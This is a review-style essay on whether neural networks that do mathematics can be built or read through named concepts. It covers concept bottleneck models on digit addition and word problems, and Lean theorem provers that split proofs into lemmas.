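On an optimistic reading, mathematical calculations in networks break down well into parts. A small share of a network's parts often does most of the calculation, changing a part can alter the answer in the expected way, and the network uses the same parts for several tasks. The clock network has an exact formula for combining its parts, which most of the image classifiers lack.

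On a more sceptical reading, these networks divide calculation into parts that no teacher would use. Schools teach addition column by column, with carrying, while the networks use waves, overlapping ranges and rough estimates. The stages for word problems look more familiar, but Qu and Gomes proposed them from theories of human problem solving before examining the network. Familiar names may suit the broad stages of a solution better than the units that carry them out.

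Whether a network's method looks messy or orderly can depend on the concepts a researcher tests. Earlier work on multiplication with wrapping found that networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a messy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking for waves in the numbers themselves, which suits addition but not multiplication. The network replaces each number with an exponent and then adds the exponents. If numbers wrap around at 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 becomes 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers looked for waves in the exponents instead, the neurons fell into clean groups, each tied to one frequency.

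## Building a concept hierarchy for mathematical problems

The networks that learned to calculate developed their own internal components, few of which match what schools teach. A designer could train a network for mathematics with named units from the start, as in concept bottleneck models for images. The case for trying this is that mathematics has named concepts, these concepts build on one another, and solutions break into steps. This is broadly true, but the image models also need a fixed list of concepts, each either present or absent, with labelled examples and a hierarchy with a fixed number of levels.

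### A list of concepts and their order

School mathematics nearly has a fixed list of concepts. *ConceptMath* (2024), for example, scores language models separately on each concept in elementary and middle-school mathematics, though it tests only their answers, not their internal units.

Harder problems may need a concept that nobody has listed. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues that people often invent abstractions when existing methods become too tedious, and gives logarithms as an example. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, a table of logarithms turns a long multiplication into an addition. A bottleneck model whose concept list predated logarithms would have no unit for them. Bird classifiers are also limited to their listed concepts, but a new photograph of a bird rarely needs a new one.

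Some mathematical concepts form hierarchies like those in the image models. A number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, just as a border collie is a dog, and a program can label as many examples of divisibility as needed. But many concepts are linked only by their definitions. Textbooks define derivatives using limits, yet a student can differentiate x² with a memorised rule and never calculate a limit. A model therefore can't infer from "derivative" that a solution will involve limits, the way it can infer "vegetables" from "onions".

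An annotator can label a striped wing by looking at it, but the concept that solves a mathematical problem may not appear in the problem. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corner squares off a plain board of 64 squares and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the rest. The standard solution colours the squares black and white, as on a chessboard. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. An annotator could label this problem "colouring" only after finding that solution. Other problems have several solutions that use different concepts.

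### Roles and steps

*Foundation of Intelligence* (2025), a review of research on word problems, describes a solution as an expression made of operators, constants and the numbers in the problem. In its example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so she earns 12/60 × 50 = $10, where the solver has to supply the constant 60. A model that can combine symbols freely can build an unlimited number of such expressions from a short list, so a fixed list is not a serious obstacle.

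Units that record only presence or absence do not allow this. The invented problems below all begin with a farmer who has 28 apples and end with the question of how many bags the farmer fills.

| The farmer then | Calculation | Bags |
|---|---|---|
| gives away 8 and packs the rest in bags of 4 | (28 − 8) / 4 | 5 |
| gives away 4 and packs the rest in bags of 8 | (28 − 4) / 8 | 3 |
| gives away 8, then another 4, and packs the rest in bags of 4 | (28 − 8 − 4) / 4 | 4 |

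Each problem contains the numbers 4, 8 and 28, and each solution uses subtraction and division. A bottleneck with one yes-or-no unit for each number and each operation would have the same activations for all three problems, so it would give the same answer each time.

More specific units, such as "gives away 8" and "bags of 4", would separate the first two problems. But the third would also need units for a second gift, and a problem with ten gifts would need ten sets. The designer would have to decide in advance how many steps a problem can have. Image hierarchies avoid this because the number of levels between "vegetables" and "onions" is the same for every picture.

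Having a unit for every skill would not be enough either. *STaD* (2026) looks for the smallest set of reasoning steps that a language model must be given to solve a problem. It finds that a model can apply a skill in isolation but fail when it has to coordinate that skill with others. On a set of hard problems, the most common obstacle was translating the words into mathematics, which includes deciding what role each number plays.

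### Digit addition with a hierarchy

The task closest to mathematics in the study by Hill and colleagues is adding two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 6. The model takes an image of both digits and predicts one of 13 possible sums. The only concepts labelled in the training data were whether the first digit is greater than 3 and whether the second is. Concept Splitting then searched for the held-out concepts, such as "the first digit is 6".

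| Model | Accuracy on sums | ROC-AUC for individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 94% | – |
| concept bottleneck model | 23% | – |
| CEM | 92% | – |
| CEM with splitting | 93% | 0.93 |
| HiCEM without splitting (control) | 93% | 0.86 |
| HiCEM with splitting | 92% | 0.93 |

The hierarchy does not explain the gap between 23% and 92%, since the ordinary CEM also reaches 92% and the control reaches 93% without any labels for individual digits. The bottleneck model does badly because its two concepts give too little information about the sum. If both digits are greater than 3, there are nine equally likely pairs, and the best guess, 10, is right for three of them. Over all 49 pairs, a classifier given only the two true concept labels could be right at most 13 times, or 27%. The vectors in the CEM and HiCEM can encode the digit itself.

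Once the vectors contain the digits, the final linear layer can do the addition. Suppose one coordinate equals the first digit a and another equals the second digit b. The layer can give each possible sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

which is highest when s = a + b. For 4 and 5, the score is 81 for a sum of 9 and 80 for sums of 8 and 10. The weights depend only on s, so this is an ordinary linear classifier. It needs no intermediate steps and no units for individual digits. The trained models may use a different rule, but the example shows that the task does not require a hierarchy.

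Splitting did improve recognition of the individual digits, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.86 to 0.93. These scores are less impressive given how well the supplied concepts can do by themselves. If all digits are equally common, a unit that detected only "greater than 3" would have a ROC-AUC of 0.83 for "is 6", because it would rank every 6 above the digits from 0 to 3 and tie it with 4 and 5. The score is the same for 4 and 5 and is 0.75 for each digit from 0 to 3, so the average over all seven digits is 0.79.

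The discovered hierarchy describes which digits are in the picture. It has no concept for carrying a 1 or for an intermediate result, so the experiment mainly tests handwriting recognition. The rule-based reasoner of Debot and colleagues comes closer to structured calculation, but it relies on addition rules that the researchers supplied.

### Word problems with numbers as concepts

At least one concept bottleneck model, in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), has been applied to written problems. It was tested on MAWPS, a collection of about 3,300 arithmetic and simple algebra problems in English. The concepts are the numbers in a problem, in order of appearance, so each unit holds a quantity instead of recording presence or absence. A selector like the one in the rule-based reasoner uses the problem text to pick a formula from a short list,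 and the model applies this formula to the numbers it has extracted.

In the symbolic version, the researchers choose which operations to allow, and a search program looks for formulas that fit the training problems. With N₀, N₁ and N₂ for the three numbers, it found these four, apart from tiny errors in the coefficients:

- N₀ × (N₁ − N₂)
- N₀ × (N₁ + N₂)
- N₂ × (N₀ + N₁)
- N₂ × (N₀ − N₁)

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes, sells 5, and keeps 4 toys in each box. The last formula gives the number of toys left, 4 × (12 − 5) = 28. If the shop had received 5 more boxes instead, the third formula would apply to the same three numbers and give 68. The formula therefore determines each number's role, which the yes-or-no units could not express.

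| Model | Average error in the answer |
|---|---|
| ordinary network | 0.79 |
| CEM | 0.76 |
| concept bottleneck model (one linear formula) | 5.43 |
| four linear formulas | 2.64 |
| four formulas found by search | 1.40 |
| four correct formulas, supplied by the researchers | 1.00 |

Even with the correct formulas, the model is off by 1 on average, because it estimates the numbers from a vector that summarises the text. These estimates are off by about 0.25, and multiplication magnifies the error. If the model estimates 5.25 boxes sold instead of 5, its answer is 27 toys instead of 28. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the estimates with the true numbers, the symbolic model's error fell almost to zero, so the selector must nearly always have picked a suitable formula. A program that copied the numbers directly from the text would probably remove most of the error.

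Choosing among four formulas also limits leakage, since at most two bits of information can bypass the concepts through that choice. But the selector is a weak point here too. It doesn't explain its choice, and deciding what to calculate is often the hardest part of a word problem. A user would see "4 × (12 − 5)" without learning why the model subtracted.

The task is also much narrower than the dataset's name suggests. De Santis and colleagues kept only problems that fit the four most common formulas, all of which use three numbers and two operations. None of these formulas can solve the problem about Weng's pay, which gives two numbers and needs a division by 60. The list of allowed operations must also include those a problem needs. The average error was 2.73 when the researchers allowed only addition and subtraction, and 1.29 when they added multiplication. A longer list would cover more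 problems, but the number of possible formulas grows quickly with the number of steps.

Ordinary text could be a more flexible bottleneck than a fixed list of concepts. The models in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) write a summary of what a student seems to know, then use it to predict how the student will answer new questions. The summary can mention a misconception that no designer thought to list. However, these models do not solve the problems themselves.

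A similar model for solving problems would write a plan in one stage and calculate the answer from the plan alone in the next. The second stage must not receive the original problem, because it could then ignore the plan, and the plan would be no more reliable than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Apparently no one has published a test of a concept bottleneck language model on general mathematics, or a study that trains a hierarchical concept network to solve general mathematical problems.

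### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Systems that prove theorems already break problems into named steps. Many of them write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof can state an intermediate result, or lemma, and put the word "sorry" in place of its proof. Lean then checks the rest of the argument as if the lemma were proved, so the system can check the outline before filling in the details.

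For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n could have this outline:

| Name | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| A | n² + n = n(n + 1) | – |
| B | n or n + 1 is even | – |
| C | n(n + 1) is even | B |
| theorem | n² + n is even | A and C |

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) used outlines like this to create training data. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, explained its approach to a theorem in words and wrote an outline in Lean with the proof of every lemma left blank. A much smaller model then tried to prove the lemmas one by one, and could use the earlier ones as assumptions. When it proved them all, a program assembled the complete proof. The researchers kept hundreds of cases in which the small model had failed to prove the theorem directly but could prove every lemma.

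They trained the final model on these proofs together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, then rewarded it for each new proof that Lean accepted. At first, its proofs often departed from the lemmas it had planned, so early in training they also rewarded proofs that contained all the planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. The finished model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems, but only 49 of 658 in PutnamBench, which contains university competition problems.

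A fixed outline is a problem when one of its lemmas is false or too hard to prove. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai et al., 2026) lets the system revise the outline. A language model first writes a graph of definitions and lemmas, called a blueprint, and specifies which earlier results each lemma may use. The system then tries to prove the lemmas in parallel, giving each attempt only the results specified for that lemma. In the example above, the attempt on C would receive B but not A. If an attempt fails, the model may split the lemma, change its statement or give it access to other results, while keeping the lemmas already proved.

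One blueprint included the claim that every non-decreasing function with whole-number values that satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b) has the form f(n) = nᵏ. The system disproved this with the function that is always zero, since nᵏ equals 1 when n is 1. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. The system disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 of these problems, and 16 rounds of revision raised the total to 508 (75.6%). Chung and colleagues also compared several methods that used the same language model.

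| Method | miniF2F | Sample of 200 PutnamBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| whole proof at once, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| whole proof with access to Lean and a search tool, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| repeated splitting into subgoals (Hilbert, an earlier system) | 83.6% | – |
| blueprint with revisions | 99.2% | 76.0% |

On easier problems, a model that can test its proof in Lean does almost as well without a blueprint as with one, and clearly better than repeated splitting. The blueprint helps more on harder problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of these systems, reports that Hilbert scored 99.2% on miniF2F with stronger language models, so the result also depends on the models that do the splitting.

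More steps do not necessarily make a better proof. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports that an extra stage of training raised its smaller model's average number of intermediate steps on hard problems from 5.1 to 9.6. A DeepSeek model used for comparison wrote even more steps and solved more problems, but the number of steps alone did not explain its success.

Finding the right lemmas can be harder than proving them. Chung and colleagues studied nine problems that their system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. After another language model supplied a proof of each problem in ordinary mathematical prose, the system built blueprints from these proofs and solved all nine. Someone chooses the concepts in an image hierarchy before training, and every picture uses the same ones, but the mathematical system needs a new hierarchy for each problem.

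### The proof and the network that wrote it

A proof in Lean has many of the properties that the flower classifier was designed to have. Anyone can replace the proof of lemma B with a different one, and the rest still holds because it depends only on the statement of B. Lean rejects a faulty proof of B, so no later step can compensate for it, whereas the flower classifier's combining layer could compensate for a faulty part. The blueprint also limits what each proof attempt can use, much as cropping limited each part detector to its own part of the picture.

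The names and descriptions of the lemmas are less reliable, because Lean checks only the formal statements. In one blueprint, a lemma was meant to formalize the fact that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary form. Lean's library lists binary digits in the reverse of the usual order, so the formal statement was false and the system disproved it. But if a formal statement is true, Lean will accept it even when it doesn't match its English description. A person still has to compare the two, just as someone has to check whether a "petal" unit responds to petals.

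We also learn very little about a network's units by reading a proof it wrote. The proof would pass the same checks if it came from another network, a person or a lucky guess. If a model proves lemma B, one of its units may represent "even", or that information may be spread over thousands of units that also do other things. Finding out which is true requires the methods researchers used on the networks that calculate.

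Even a proof whose every step has been checked may not give people concepts they can follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how several independent programs checked the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the proof has 175,187 modules and that the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human yet understood it.

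Proofs could still help researchers train or test named units. At each point in a Lean proof, a program can record what remains to be proved and which results the proof uses next. The program could label thousands of these points with concepts such as "the goal is about divisibility" or "the next step splits the problem into cases". Researchers could then train units on the labels and overwrite the units' activations to see whether the next step changes accordingly. This method would not need one label per problem, and it would allow proofs with different numbers of steps. It would miss any concept that the labelling program had no rule for, including one that the network had formed during the proof.
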